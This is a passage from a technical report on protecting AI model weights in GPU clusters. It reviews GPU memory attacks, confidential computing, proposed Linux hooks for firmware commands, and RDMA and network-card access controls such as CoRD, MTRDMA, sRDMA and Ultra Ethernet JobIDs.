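*NVBleed* (2025) describes covert and side channels on NVLink itself. Dutta and colleagues had already passed data covertly between GPUs joined by NVLink, although Zhang and colleagues point out that the GPUs in that study came with no promise of isolation. Jain and colleagues class the NVLink studies as timing attacks, which they say reveal only general properties such as a model's size or architecture.

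The warning that another customer's GPU could read a model's memory over NVLink is based on *ReDMArk*, which tested RDMA network cards and so isn't evidence about NVLink. The risk could still be real if every GPU in a rack is in one NVLink partition.

### From a GPU program to the whole machine

GPUBreach is more serious than the timing attacks because it gives the attacker the data itself. The attacker only needs to run an ordinary program on the GPU, without physical access or a hidden sender.

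In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) changed bits in the GPU's page tables, which determine what memory each program can reach. They used Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips that lets a program change bits in one row of memory by rapidly accessing the rows next to it. Their program could then read and write all of the GPU's memory, including other programs' data. They extracted language model weights and secret encryption keys. They also altered one instruction in NVIDIA's code, which cut the accuracy of some models from as much as 80% to zero.

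The researchers then extended the attack from the GPU to the rest of the machine. NVIDIA's driver keeps some data in main memory where the GPU can write to it, and the driver uses that data without checking it. By corrupting this data, the researchers made the driver write to other parts of the kernel's memory and obtained root access. The IOMMU was on, but it didn't stop the attack because the GPU wrote only to addresses it had permission to use. An attacker who can write to kernel memory could presumably switch off SELinux too.

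The researchers tested an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU that some cloud providers also offer. It uses GDDR6 memory, and they turned off error correction (ECC), which can detect or repair changed bits. This setting is realistic because they found two cloud providers that left ECC off by default, and turning it on can slow these GPUs by up to 10%.

Large AI clusters mostly use GPUs with a different kind of memory, HBM, and Lin and colleagues knew of no successful Rowhammer attack on the HBM in server GPUs. But an NVIDIA security notice suggests that several generations of its GPUs may be affected, including Hopper and Blackwell. Turning on ECC is a sensible precaution, though Rowhammer has sometimes worked on ordinary memory despite ECC. An administrator can also use SELinux to stop programs that don't need the GPU from opening its device files.

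### Scattering the weights

Stolen weights are easier to use if they are in order, and in GPU memory they usually are. PyTorch and vLLM, two common tools for running models, place weights in large continuous blocks, roughly in layer order. CloakLM, the defence that Jain and colleagues published in June 2026, breaks up this arrangement.

CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters their contents across GPU memory in 2 MB pages. The GPU's page tables track these pages, so the model runs as before. CloakLM also fills idle capacity on the PCIe link with harmless traffic. In one test, this raised the time to copy 48 GB from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

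The researchers then simulated an attack on L40S GPUs. They started with a copy of the GPU's memory, the model's architecture, and a correct input and output for checking their guesses. They grouped neighbouring pages and tried different orders until the model produced the right output. In about eight hours, they rebuilt up to 11 GB of a model, or 16 layers of Llama, when CloakLM was off, but couldn't rebuild even 64 MB when it was on.

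A 64 MB block fills 32 pages, which can go in about 2.6 × 10^35 different orders, too many to try. An attacker might still be able to work out the right order, for example by comparing each page with the public weights if the model is a fine-tuned version of a public one.

The page tables may offer an even easier way to put the scattered pages back in order. The GPU keeps them in its own memory, and Zhang and colleagues could efficiently find and extract them from a memory copy. An attacker with a complete copy of GPU memory would therefore seem to have the page tables, although Jain and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't. The layers would still be in random order, but sorting them is a much smaller problem.

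CloakLM's stated goal is "cost imposition, not secrecy". It hides only the arrangement of the weights and leaves them unencrypted. Jain and colleagues would consider the defence successful if rebuilding a model took more effort than training an equivalent one, but an eight-hour test of one method can't establish that.

Their evidence on PCIe snooping is weaker. They didn't have an analyser, so they recorded transfers in software and simulated the packets that Hermes would have captured. Shuffling the layers cut the accuracy of a stolen two-class model from about 0.9 to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. They didn't repeat this test with a language model.

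CloakLM takes about 300 lines of code and adds little overhead. Loading an 8-billion-parameter model takes roughly nine seconds longer because of the extra PCIe traffic, and there is no measurable slowdown afterwards if CloakLM reshuffles the pages only occasionally. It could be a useful extra on rented hardware.

However, it assumes a trusted host. Anyone who controls the operating system, the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) or the GPU's driver can find the weights in their proper order. The memory copies in the first test appear to need the same kind of access, since Jain and colleagues made them with the technique from *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, which relies on a modified driver.

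### What confidential computing encrypts and checks

With confidential computing, the model's owner doesn't have to trust the host. The owner runs the model in a confidential virtual machine, and the processor encrypts that machine's memory so that the cloud operator's software can't read it. Some AMD and Intel processors support this, and NVIDIA GPUs from the Hopper generation onwards can join the protected area.

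Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, examined how this works on the H100, a Hopper GPU:

1. The GPU checks NVIDIA's signature on its firmware before running it.
2. The driver in the virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret, and derive encryption keys from it.
3. The GPU signs an attestation report, which lets the owner check that the GPU is genuine and running the expected firmware before sending it any weights.
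4. The virtual machine encrypts the weights and puts them in an unprotected area of main memory, called a bounce buffer. The GPU collects them and decrypts them into its own memory.

An analyser on the PCIe link would then record encrypted data, so Hermes shouldn't work as published. Bounce buffers require extra copying. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a way to avoid the buffers by encrypting the link in hardware. The processor, the GPU and any PCIe switch between them must all support it.

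The protection changes as the weights move through the system.

| Where the weights are | Protection in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Virtual machine's main memory | Encrypted by the processor |
| PCIe link | Encrypted |
| GPU memory | Not encrypted, but the GPU blocks access from outside |
| NVLink | Depends on the GPU generation |
| Network between racks | None, unless the owner adds encryption |

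The weights in GPU memory aren't encrypted, as Jain and colleagues point out. Gu and colleagues explain that the GPU needs plaintext to do its calculations. An outsider would have to probe the memory physically to read the weights, and confidential computing doesn't claim to prevent that. Probing would be hard because HBM sits inside the same package as the GPU, and the attempt could easily destroy the chip.

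Hopper servers with eight GPUs use a mode called Protected PCIe, which doesn't encrypt NVLink traffic because NVIDIA removed that encryption to improve performance. Jain and colleagues therefore overstate Hopper's protection when they say that confidential mode encrypts the NVLink connections between protected GPUs. Protected PCIe assigns all eight GPUs and their four NVLink switches to one virtual machine, which keeps other customers off the links but wouldn't stop someone with a suitable physical probe from reading the traffic.

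Blackwell GPUs have hardware that encrypts NVLink at close to full speed, according to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* A user there later reported that the encryption worked on systems with eight B200 GPUs. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's next-generation rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, encrypts every link among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. NVIDIA says the system is in full production.

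Jain and colleagues correctly say that confidential computing stops protecting data at the edge of the NVLink domain. It doesn't encrypt InfiniBand or Ethernet traffic between racks, and a single machine without confidential mode can break the protection for a job that spans several machines.

Citing earlier studies, they estimate that this protection adds about 10% to 20% to latency, and say that most models therefore run without it. The slowdown probably varies a lot, and should be smaller for programs that seldom move data over PCIe. In its Secure AI operations guide, NVIDIA (2025) recommends a recent version of the OpenSSL encryption library for its faster encryption, and says that systems with bounce buffers gain the most from it. Encrypting the link in hardware should reduce the slowdown further.

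### GPUDirect RDMA doesn't work in this mode

The operations guide, released in November 2025, lists GPUDirect RDMA as unsupported. A GPU in one of the confidential modes the guide covers therefore can't exchange data directly with a network card. The guide predates Vera Rubin, so it doesn't settle whether the newer system will allow this.

Without GPUDirect RDMA, data for another rack has to pass through the virtual machine's main memory, where software can encrypt it before it leaves. If the data then travels over TCP, SELinux and the firewall in the virtual machine can check it too. Confidential mode therefore restores some of the kernel's control as a side effect, but it removes a fast path that large training jobs rely on. Losing that path would affect a model much less if it fits on the GPUs in one protected server or rack.

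The guide also lists MIG as unsupported, so the leaks between partitions described above don't arise on a GPU in these modes. Programs can't pass handles for GPU memory outside the trusted boundary. In single-GPU mode, a program can't open another GPU's memory, but Protected PCIe allows this among GPUs in the same virtual machine.

An operator using NVIDIA's software for confidential containers can't protect only some of a server's GPUs. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* say every GPU on the host must be in confidential mode, and a virtual machine with more than one GPU must be assigned all of the host's GPUs.

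### Programs that already have permission

CloakLM and confidential computing keep outsiders away from the weights, but both must give an authorised program the weights in usable form. If that program is malicious or compromised, neither defence stops it from sending the weights elsewhere over a connection it is allowed to use. Gu and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromises the confidential virtual machine also defeats the GPU's protection, because the virtual machine holds the weights before the GPU receives them and controls the GPU's setup.

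Mandatory access control can restrict the authorised program itself, for example by denying trainer_t a network socket or the RDMA device. In a confidential virtual machine, the owner must load the SELinux policy into the virtual machine's own kernel, because the host's kernel has no access to the files and processes inside. The cloud operator's monitoring tools have no access either, so if the owner's policy is too loose, confidential computing may also help hide theft of the weights.

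## Could the kernel regain control, and at what cost?

The kernel could check every RDMA request, and this would probably slow the large transfers that carry model weights only slightly. It would slow small messages much more, and a GPU that posts its own requests can't make system calls. Engineers and researchers have also proposed lighter checks that run only while a program sets up its connection.

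### A hook for firmware commands

A network card runs its own software, called firmware, and the kernel's driver controls the card by sending it commands. On NVIDIA's mlx5 cards, programs can write some of these commands themselves and ask the kernel to pass them on. RDMA programs do this through an interface called DevX. *fwctl/mlx5* (Meiohas, 2026) describes another interface, fwctl, as a way to debug, configure and provision a device.

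Linux checks whether a program may use these interfaces, but it has no good way to allow one firmware command and refuse another. In March 2026, Chiara Meiohas and Leon Romanovsky of NVIDIA proposed a new LSM hook to fill this gap. *Firmware LSM hook* (Romanovsky, 2026) describes the hook as running after the driver assembles a command and just before the command goes to the card. A security module would receive the whole command, the device's identity, and a value showing whether the command came through RDMA or fwctl.

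Programs send both kinds of command through ioctl calls, which already trigger a hook named file_ioctl. For RDMA, that hook runs before the driver has copied the details of the command from the program's memory, so a security module has little to judge. The driver may also change the command afterwards. In an example Romanovsky gave, the driver fills in a field identifying the process, which stops one process from reaching another's objects in the firmware.

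DevX matters for AI clusters because GPU-initiated networking depends on it. *SigmaTrace* (Baydamirli and Unat, 2026) describes how this software creates a queue pair on mlx5 cards by sending a DevX command that contains the send queue's location and size and the connection type. Linux has no LSM check at that point on RoCE, but with the new hook, a security module could read the command and refuse it.

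The hook might also allow rules about destinations. The card needs the other machine's address to connect a RoCE queue pair, so a security module that received the connecting command could in principle check the address against a list. RoCE would then have the kind of rule that SELinux's partition check provides only on InfiniBand.

But the proposal changed only the DevX and fwctl code, so a program that creates its queue pair through the ordinary verbs wouldn't trigger the hook. Blocking that route too would take another hook in the ordinary set-up code.

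### The argument over who reads the command

Paul Moore, who maintains the LSM framework, objected that NVIDIA had supplied a hook but no code that used it. Under the kernel's rules, a new LSM hook needs a meaningful implementation in at least one security module in the kernel, such as SELinux. NVIDIA wanted administrators to write their policies as BPF programs, which don't meet this requirement.

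Romanovsky replied that the kernel can interpret very little of a firmware command. The format differs between vendors and sometimes between firmware versions from one vendor, so only someone who knew the particular card could write the policy. Smalley suggested that SELinux could filter commands by number, as it already does for ioctls, but knew of no security module that could filter the full contents of variable-length commands. Romanovsky thought that filtering by number alone would be useless in practice, because the same number can come with different parameters.

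Moore then proposed reversing the check, so that the card's firmware would request the kernel's permission before doing anything sensitive. The firmware could do this because it already has to interpret each command. The administrator would have to trust the firmware, but almost everyone who uses a network card already does.

Romanovsky objected that this would add a call for every command, even on machines with no security module. Moore answered that the firmware could check once whether any module used the call, and store the result. Romanovsky's other objection, which was harder to answer, was that he didn't expect card makers to describe their commands in a common form. He pointed to a type of connection that only NVIDIA's cards have.

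Moore's idea is better suited to mandatory access control because one SELinux rule could cover cards from several makers, but all those makers would have to change their firmware, which an administrator can't arrange. NVIDIA's version would work with existing cards but would need a separate policy for each vendor. Romanovsky described its purpose only as letting operators turn off firmware functions they didn't want. Romanovsky also said that this wasn't a security-sensitive operation that needed strict restriction, which is a weaker commitment than someone guarding model weights would want.

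### From a general hook to fwctl alone

Romanovsky posted a second version on 31 March, this time with a hook for BPF only. Meiohas called BPF "the natural fit" because a BPF program can match one device's format. Moore rejected this version on 9 April because it used parts of the LSM framework without offering a hook that other security modules could share. He said that NVIDIA could build a full LSM hook or a BPF hook outside the framework, but not a mixture.

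Jason Gunthorpe, a maintainer of fwctl, compared the idea to secmark, in which the host firewall labels packets and SELinux uses the labels to decide which packets to allow. An administrator could similarly load a program that labels firmware commands. This would separate the vendor-specific work of reading a command from the decision whether to allow it.

Moore thought the comparison failed. A typical SELinux rule lets a subject perform an action on an object. Here the process is the subject, the command is the action and the card is the object, whereas secmark labels an object, the packet. Moore also asked how a security module should handle commands introduced after its policy was written. Allowing them all could create a security gap, and refusing them all could break working software after an update.

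The hook's supporters disagreed about how stable the commands were. Gunthorpe said there would be rules old software could follow to ignore or reject anything new it didn't understand. Romanovsky called that wishful thinking for any cards except NVIDIA's mlx5 line. Gunthorpe answered that he would remove from fwctl any device that broke the rules.

On 4 May, Moore proposed a simpler hook, for fwctl only, that would run after the kernel had copied the request. A security module could use fwctl's own broad categories, such as changing the configuration or reading or writing debugging information, so it wouldn't need to understand any vendor's commands. Romanovsky replied on 12 May that NVIDIA wanted both fwctl and DevX, with fwctl the higher priority, and that his complaint about the existing ioctl hook was about RDMA verbs.

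The two sides had not agreed on a hook by then, and it is unclear whether NVIDIA has posted a third version since. Moore's hook looks the easiest to get into the kernel. It could protect a card's configuration, which is worth doing when only the card checks each transfer, but it would not change RDMA set-up.

### A check inside the RDMA library

MTRDMA, published in November 2026, does not change the kernel. Wang and colleagues designed it to stop one cloud customer from crowding out another, a problem Kim and colleagues had demonstrated on BlueField-3 cards.

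They first reproduced an earlier attack on a ConnectX-6 card, which has about 2 MB of fast memory for connection details. A victim sent one-megabyte messages over four queue pairs at 91.5 Gbps. A neighbour then created 100 queue pairs and sent 512-byte messages on them, and the victim's speed fell to 63 Gbps and eventually to 3.3 Gbps. The link still had ample spare capacity, with total traffic of only about 38 Gbps. The victim slowed down because the neighbour's connection details had displaced the victim's from the fast memory.

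Software can't force a card to drop a connection's details from this memory while the connection exists. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that the check has to come before the card creates the queue pair. In their tests, the victim still lost 87% to 88% of its speed under two existing systems that divide bandwidth among connections.

They also set conditions for a system that cloud operators could use immediately. It must run customers' programs unmodified, use an ordinary card and leave the data path unchanged. It must also leave the kernel, drivers and firmware unchanged, because operators run vendor-tested versions and any change requires a long round of new tests. This rules out a new LSM hook and leaves either a separate supervising process or the RDMA library inside each customer's program.

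Wang and colleagues chose the library because it can check a quota in about 0.13 microseconds, while a supervisor takes 20 to 35. This difference matters less when creating a queue pair, which took about 240 microseconds in their tests without MTRDMA and 276 with it. MTRDMA itself therefore added roughly as much time as a supervisor would. They also say that a shared supervisor would make customers wait for each other, but programs in their tests already had to wait their turn for the kernel to create queue pairs. A supervisor would slow memory registration proportionally more, because registration takes only about 20 microseconds. For a site that cares more about security than start-up time, a supervisor that customers can't tamper with may be worth the delay.

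The quotas were effective against crowding. In a second run of the attack, they cut the victim's loss from 94.5% to 0.08%. When the neighbour instead registered 16,384 small memory regions, the victim lost 76.3% without MTRDMA and 0.1% with it. MTRDMA takes no part in the transfers, so, as expected, it had no measurable effect on bandwidth after set-up.

Linux's existing RDMA control group gave cruder protection. When it limited the neighbour to 20 objects, the victim lost about 30% of its speed. The control group also counts queue pairs and memory regions together, so the same limit let a database program register only 13 of the 1,000 memory regions it needed.

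### Why its designers call it containment

Wang and colleagues call MTRDMA a "resource-containment layer rather than a security boundary". A customer's program can avoid MTRDMA's checks because they run in the program's own process.

They tested several ways of doing so:

| Program's behaviour | Queue pairs created | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Never loads the MTRDMA library | 0 of 100 | A guard on the device file |
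| Loads the library but calls the original functions | 100 of 100 | Nothing |
| Same, with a control group limit of 20 objects | 9 of 100 | The kernel |
| Sends raw commands to the kernel | 20 of 20 | Nothing below the kernel's limit |

The customer's usage count stayed at zero during the successful bypasses. MTRDMA regularly compares its counts with the kernel's, and it corrected the differences within about a second, but it can't identify who caused them. A customer could also forge another's usage count to block new connections, and could do so again after each correction. Customers can't write to the memory that holds the quotas.

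One of the queue pairs created with raw commands later sent a 27-byte message. A thief would need only one queue pair to steal model weights, so limiting the number of queue pairs wouldn't protect the weights even if nobody could evade the limit. MTRDMA doesn't check where a connection goes or which memory a program registers.

GPU-initiated networking may bypass the quotas even if its users don't intend it to, because MTRDMA's library checks cover the standard verbs for creating queue pairs, while GPU-initiated software creates them through DevX. An operator would have to add checks for DevX or fall back on the control group.

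The guard on the device file would help most against theft, and SELinux can do the same job with a label on that file. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a program can get past their guard by receiving an open file descriptor from another process. SELinux's check on received descriptors could prevent this, provided the two processes have different labels.

### Putting the kernel back in every transfer

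If the kernel checks a program only during set-up, the program can send as much as it likes afterwards. *CoRD* (Planeta, Bierbaum and colleagues, 2023) restores the check on each request by giving up kernel bypass while keeping the rest of RDMA.

Researchers first asked how much of RDMA's speed comes from kernel bypass, since zero-copy and polling also contribute. With zero-copy, the card takes data straight from the program's memory, so the kernel doesn't have to copy it. With polling, the program keeps checking for finished work instead of waiting for an interrupt. The researchers changed a standard benchmark to remove the benefit of one technique at a time. To remove the benefit of kernel bypass, they added a trivial system call.

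Losing zero-copy slowed large messages the most, adding up to 140 microseconds per mebibyte. Kernel bypass was the least important of the three. The system call added a small, fixed delay to each message, which greatly reduced throughput for very small messages but hardly affected large ones.

CoRD applies that finding. A program uses the same verbs as before, but posting a request now takes a system call, so the kernel can refuse the request before its driver notifies the card. The card still fetches and sends the data by itself. Planeta and colleagues added or changed only about 250 lines of code in the kernel's driver and 20 in the driver that runs inside the program.

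On a pair of machines with a 100 Gbps link, CoRD lost only 1% of bandwidth with 32-kibibyte messages, while letting the kernel stop the transfer at any of about 370,000 messages a second. Bandwidth fell much further with bursts of small messages. A set of scientific programs ran with almost no slowdown on two machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud, using 128 to 240 processes. Sending ordinary IP traffic over the same InfiniBand cards also gives the kernel control of each message, but it made some programs take up to twice as long.

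These results understate CoRD's overhead a little. The scientific programs spread their system calls over many processor cores, and even the busiest sent only about 1,300 messages a second from each process. Planeta and colleagues also measured CoRD without any access rules, so the figures include the overhead of entering the kernel but not of checking rules there. However, they hadn't tried to optimise their prototype.

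A kernel check on machine B would also miss one-sided reads of its memory, because only the requesting machine's kernel can check them. In CoRD's tests, turning on the kernel path at the server added no overhead to reads. To protect weights on B, an administrator would need the check on every machine that could hold B's rkey, or a rule on B against registering memory with remote read permission. The kernel would also have to stop programs from mapping the card's doorbell registers, since a program that can write to them directly can skip the system call.

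### Why older kernel designs were slower

Tsai and Zhang (2017) had already moved RDMA into the kernel with *LITE*, mainly to let programs share its resources safely. Their laboratory, WukLab, released the *LITE* code as evidence that a kernel layer could offer both low latency and flexibility. The code was written for an earlier generation of Linux and tested on kernel 3.11.

Competing researchers reported much larger slowdowns. *Storm* (2019) describes a system outside the kernel that ran up to 17.1 times as fast as an improved version of LITE. The paper attributes LITE's slowness to kernel overhead and to sharing between kernel and user threads. *KRCore* (2022) also criticises LITE as inefficient, but its system keeps connections in the kernel because ordinary programs can't directly share their own connections with each other.

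CoRD's 1% and a 17-fold difference can both be right. *Storm*'s measurements used 128-byte items, and a fixed overhead per request has a large effect on requests that small. LITE and KRCore also do more work in the kernel because they share connections between programs, whereas CoRD leaves each program with its own queue pairs and adds little beyond the system call. For an administrator who only wants to allow or refuse requests, CoRD is the closer comparison.

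### Letting the receiving processor finish the write

Another approach restores a software check on the receiving machine. *Faster Offloads by Unloading them* (Fragkouli and Vanbever, 2025) presents uRDMA, which was built to make small writes faster and, as a side effect, checks each one in software.

Under uRDMA, a write can take a slower-looking route:

1. The sender's software redirects the write to a temporary buffer on the other machine, along with the intended address.
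2. The receiving card places the data there and notifies the receiving program.
3. Software on the receiving machine checks the address, size, key and permission against its own records.
4. The processor copies the data to its final place.

With a single memory region, a write's round trip took about 3.4 microseconds with uRDMA, which does not use the hardware for part of the work, and 2.6 with ordinary RDMA. With about a million regions, the card could no longer keep all the address translations in its fast memory, and uRDMA took 31% less time, at 3.5 microseconds against 5.1.

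The tests used 16-byte writes. Copying a large tensor a second time would waste much of what RDMA saves, and the sender's software selects which writes take the slower route. The check repeats the card's comparison of keys and addresses and doesn't apply an administrator's rules. But software could add such a rule or write a log entry at step 3, and an ordinary one-sided write has no equivalent step.

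### Which AI workloads could bear the cost?

The total time that kernel checks add depends on the number of requests, and large transfers need few requests. The table shows the kernel time for sending a 140-gigabyte model, assuming each check takes one microsecond.

| Message size | Requests | Total kernel time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte | 140 | 0.14 milliseconds |
| 1 megabyte | 140,000 | 0.14 seconds |
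| 32 kibibytes | 4.3 million | 4.3 seconds |
| 4 kibibytes | 34 million | 34 seconds |

At 400 Gbps, the transfer takes about 2.8 seconds. With one-megabyte messages, the checks would occupy one processor core for about 5% of that time, and most of this work could overlap with the transfer. With 32-kibibyte messages, one core couldn't keep up, and the program would have to spread its requests over several.

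Loading weights, saving checkpoints and copying a model to another machine should therefore tolerate the check easily. These are also the transfers an administrator would most want to control. Even with one-gigabyte messages, the kernel could refuse the remaining requests after a policy change, and at most a few gigabytes already in the card's queue would still be sent.

The overhead of kernel checks would probably be acceptable for exchanging gradients during training too, at least where the software sends them in large blocks. Baydamirli and Unat recorded RDMA operations on the processor side while 128 GPUs ran AllReduce, which training software commonly uses to combine gradients, and the recording added 1.3% overhead. They intercepted library calls and didn't enter the kernel each time, so a CoRD-style check would add more. Looking for completions sends no data, so the kernel could reduce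 the overhead by checking only the requests and letting programs look for completions without a system call.

CoRD is a much worse fit for some inference workloads. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token goes to a few specialised parts of the model, which may sit on different machines. The GPUs exchange this data constantly, and any delay slows the answer. Baydamirli and Unat describe software that posts the transfer requests directly from the GPU, sometimes hundreds in one run of GPU code, so CoRD has no system call to intercept.

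One way to put a processor back in the path is SigmaTrace, a tool that gives the GPU a page of ordinary memory in place of the card's doorbell. A processor thread watches the page, records each request and then rings the real doorbell. The redirection added 2% to 4% overhead, and up to 46% in a test that sent messages back and forth with tracing on.

SigmaTrace runs inside the program it observes, so a hostile program could remove it. A kernel could use the same method to enforce access rules if it never let the GPU map the real doorbell. The kernel would also have to copy each request into a queue that the GPU couldn't write to. Otherwise the program could change the destination after the kernel approved the request but before the network card read it.

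For any of these workloads, the kernel would have access to who was sending, how much and over which connection. It could limit the bytes sent, cut off a program or log each request. It couldn't distinguish weights from gradients, because SELinux's labels don't follow data into a program's memory. An administrator could approximate that distinction by limiting how much a program that has read data labeled weights_t may send outside its training partition, and a CoRD-style kernel could count the bytes.

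## Can the network card enforce the policy?

A network card handles every RDMA packet that enters or leaves its machine, including those a GPU requests without the processor's help. It can also identify each packet's queue pair, memory region and remote machine. The card already checks several of these details, so it could also check packets against an administrator's rule without a system call.

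The network card has no record of which type of program owns a queue pair or which file the data in a buffer came from. It would also have to check each packet in roughly 80 nanoseconds, because a 400 Gbps link can carry about 12 million 4-kilobyte packets per second. The policy would bind only people who can't reconfigure the card.

### Proving who sent a packet

A rule about senders is of little use if they can impersonate each other, and ordinary RDMA packets carry no proof of their origin. *sRDMA* (Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2020) proposed an extension to RDMA in which the network cards add that proof and can also encrypt the data.

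Programs can't easily enforce the policy themselves, because a one-sided operation involves no software on the receiving machine. Taranov and colleagues point out that in a two-sided operation, the receiving program can check each message only after the card has accepted it.

With sRDMA, a write works like this:

1. The two programs install the same secret key on their ends of the connection and choose a level of protection.
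2. The sending card adds a security header after the packet's normal RDMA header. Three bits that RDMA had left unused give the size of the authentication code, and zero means that there is none, so ordinary packets remain valid.
3. The card calculates the code with the key. At the lowest level of protection the code covers only the packet's headers, and at the next level it covers the whole packet. At the highest level the card also encrypts the contents.
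4. The receiving card checks the code, and writes the data into memory only if the code is right.

The cards also have to reject old packets that an attacker recorded and sent again. RDMA's own sequence number has 24 bits, so a card that sends 200 million packets a second reuses each number after about 80 milliseconds. Under sRDMA, both cards keep a 64-bit counter, which would take about 2,900 years to repeat at that rate. The packet still carries only the lowest 24 bits, and the receiving card works out the rest from the packets it has seen recently.

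These keys and counters take up space in the card's small, fast memory. Taranov (2021) reports in *SRDMA* that IPsec needs 32 bytes per connection and sRDMA needs 26, or 320 and 260 kilobytes for 10,000 connections. sRDMA can reduce its total to about 100 kilobytes by storing one key for a whole protection domain. The card then derives each connection's key from the domain's key, the addresses of the two network ports and the two queue pair numbers.

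The prototype ran on Broadcom Stingray cards, which have eight Arm processor cores and hardware for encryption. It used the link's full bandwidth and added less than 9% to latency. The Stingray is a 25 Gbps card, though, so the result is weak evidence that the same design could keep up with a 400 Gbps link.

For mandatory access control, the larger problem is that the program chooses the keys. Taranov contrasts this with IPsec, where the operating system manages the policy. A compromised training program could agree on a key with a thief's machine, and the two cards would then encrypt and authenticate the stolen weights. sRDMA also lets a client with access to some memory pass that access to another client, which is convenient for the programmer but gives the administrator even less control over who has access.

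A kernel could instead install the protection domain keys itself and never show them to programs. A program could then connect only to machines whose kernels held the same key. This would give RoCE something like InfiniBand's partitions, with cryptographic proof of membership.

### Keys for machines and keys for connections

The encryption schemes that cloud operators can buy today differ mainly in what each key is tied to. With IPsec, which NVIDIA has offered for RoCE on its ConnectX-6 Dx card since 2020, a key is normally tied to a pair of machine addresses, so it didn't stop NeVerMore's local attacker. Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI* similarly says that in AI clusters, IPsec protects traffic between two endpoints without distinguishing between workloads.

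MACsec works at a lower level and normally protects a single Ethernet link. It encrypts the IP header too, so a router has to decrypt each packet before it can forward it. The encryption protects against someone who taps a cable, but every program on the machine shares the protection.

PSP, which Google published in 2022, gives each connection its own key. The receiving card derives the key for each packet from its master key and a 32-bit number in the packet's header, so it doesn't need to store every connection's key. The sender gets the derived key when the connection is set up.

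PSP can therefore separate two users of the same machine if the software that hands out the keys gives each program only its own keys. An administrator could make that software withhold keys for forbidden destinations, but PSP itself contains no rules about who may connect to whom.

SMT, a protocol by Gao, Ma and colleagues (2024), runs in the Linux kernel and uses the encryption hardware that many cards already have for TLS. Sends go through the kernel, where a security module could check them, and the card does the computationally heavy encryption. SMT isn't RDMA, so a cluster that adopted it would lose one-sided transfers.

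| Scheme | What a key normally stands for | Can it tell two programs on one machine apart? |
|---|---|---|
| MACsec | A network link | No |
| IPsec for RoCE | A pair of machine addresses | No, unless each program has its own address |
| PSP | A connection | Yes, if each program gets only its own keys |
| Ultra Ethernet security | A group of endpoints, usually a job | Only if they are in different groups |
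| sRDMA | A connection between two queue pairs | Yes |

These schemes can also be combined. Broadcom's (2026) table of security options lists MACsec, PSP and Ultra Ethernet's group keys together for the networks that connect racks. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) criticizes encryption on the card for tying a site to particular hardware, and moves it to the switch instead.

### Ultra Ethernet's job numbers

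Ultra Ethernet is an industry consortium's alternative to RoCE for AI clusters and supercomputers. Access depends on a number called the JobID, which identifies a job, a set of processes that work together across many machines, such as one training run. This matches an administrator's idea of who is communicating more closely than the other schemes do.

In Ultra Ethernet, each packet contains the JobID, a number for the process and an index that selects one of its queues, so queue pairs aren't used as connections. A remote read or write normally also carries a memory key, much like an rkey. *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (2025) explains that the JobID authorises a sender to use a queue, and that a trusted entity therefore has to assign it. Any program that could choose its own JobID could claim to belong to the job that holds the weights.

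SemiAnalysis' *The New AI Networks* describes a trusted service on the network that creates and ends jobs. One card can contain several endpoints, each of which belongs to one job and can communicate only with endpoints that have the same JobID. A training program could then send weights to any machine in its own job, but the card would refuse a connection to another job even if both programs tried to connect. The Ultra Ethernet specification is still developing. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *UE Specification 1.0.3 release notes* (July 2026) list separate sections on authorising access to message buffers and to memory regions.

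An attacker on the network could still alter a JobID in transit, so Ultra Ethernet has an optional security layer. It adds a header of 12 or 16 bytes and a 16-byte code that reveals tampering, together less than 1% of a 4-kilobyte packet. Endpoints in the same secure domain share a group key, which saves a lot of storage because 10,000 machines form almost 50 million pairs, each of which would otherwise need its own key.

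A group key, on its own, shows only that the sender is in the group, so it would not help an investigator find out which of 10,000 machines sent something it shouldn't have. Programs in the same job also have the same rights, so an administrator who wanted to keep a data-loading program away from the weights would have to put it in a separate job.

Linux also has to connect the JobID to a process, and in April 2025 the kernel's developers were still arguing about how. Hefty (2025), in *Ultra Ethernet driver introduction*, proposed adding three kinds of object:

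- a job, which holds the JobID and which several processes can share;
- a security key, which holds the encryption settings and which processes can also share;
- a job key, which links a job to one process's protection domain.

A program would name a job key in each request, and the card would let the program send only to jobs linked to its protection domain. A program could also tie a memory region to one job key, so that members of its other jobs couldn't reach that region even with the right rkey. This way, processes could share a job without exposing their registered memory to each other.

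Hefty's message describes isolation between processes and jobs, and doesn't mention SELinux. But if the kernel creates the job objects, it could use a security module to check whether trainer_t may join a given job, just as it does to check access to partition keys on InfiniBand. Such a hook would be easier to add now than after programs depend on the interface without one.

### Limiting where a connection can go

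Cloud operators mostly use address rules to control which machines may exchange data, since encryption doesn't control this. They have found several ways to make a network card apply these rules to RDMA.

The simplest way to enforce the policy on the card is to give each customer a virtual function, one of the virtual cards that SR-IOV creates. The host's administrator can set its network address and assign it to a virtual LAN, and the customer can't change either setting from inside a virtual machine. The physical card tags outgoing packets with their virtual LAN, so switches can keep the virtual LANs separate.

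An administrator could use this within a single organisation as a substitute for InfiniBand's partitions. For example, the training container could have a virtual function on one virtual LAN, while the kernel's storage connection used another. SELinux and the container software would control which program got which virtual function, and the card would apply that assignment to every packet. However, the network can't distinguish between programs that share a virtual function. Virtual functions also don't stop customers from slowing each other down, as the tests on BlueField-3 showed.

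MasQ, a research system from 2020, allows more detailed rules. In a virtual private cloud, each customer has a private network with its own addresses and firewall rules, and customers expect those rules to apply to RDMA too. MasQ makes every control verb pass through software on the host that customers can't modify:

1. The program in the virtual machine tries to connect a queue pair to another machine's private address.
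2. The host software checks this against the customer's security rules. If the rules allow the connection, it records the connection in a table.
3. The software replaces the private address with the real one and passes the request to the card.
4. The program then sends data straight to the card, which can only deliver it to the address it was given.

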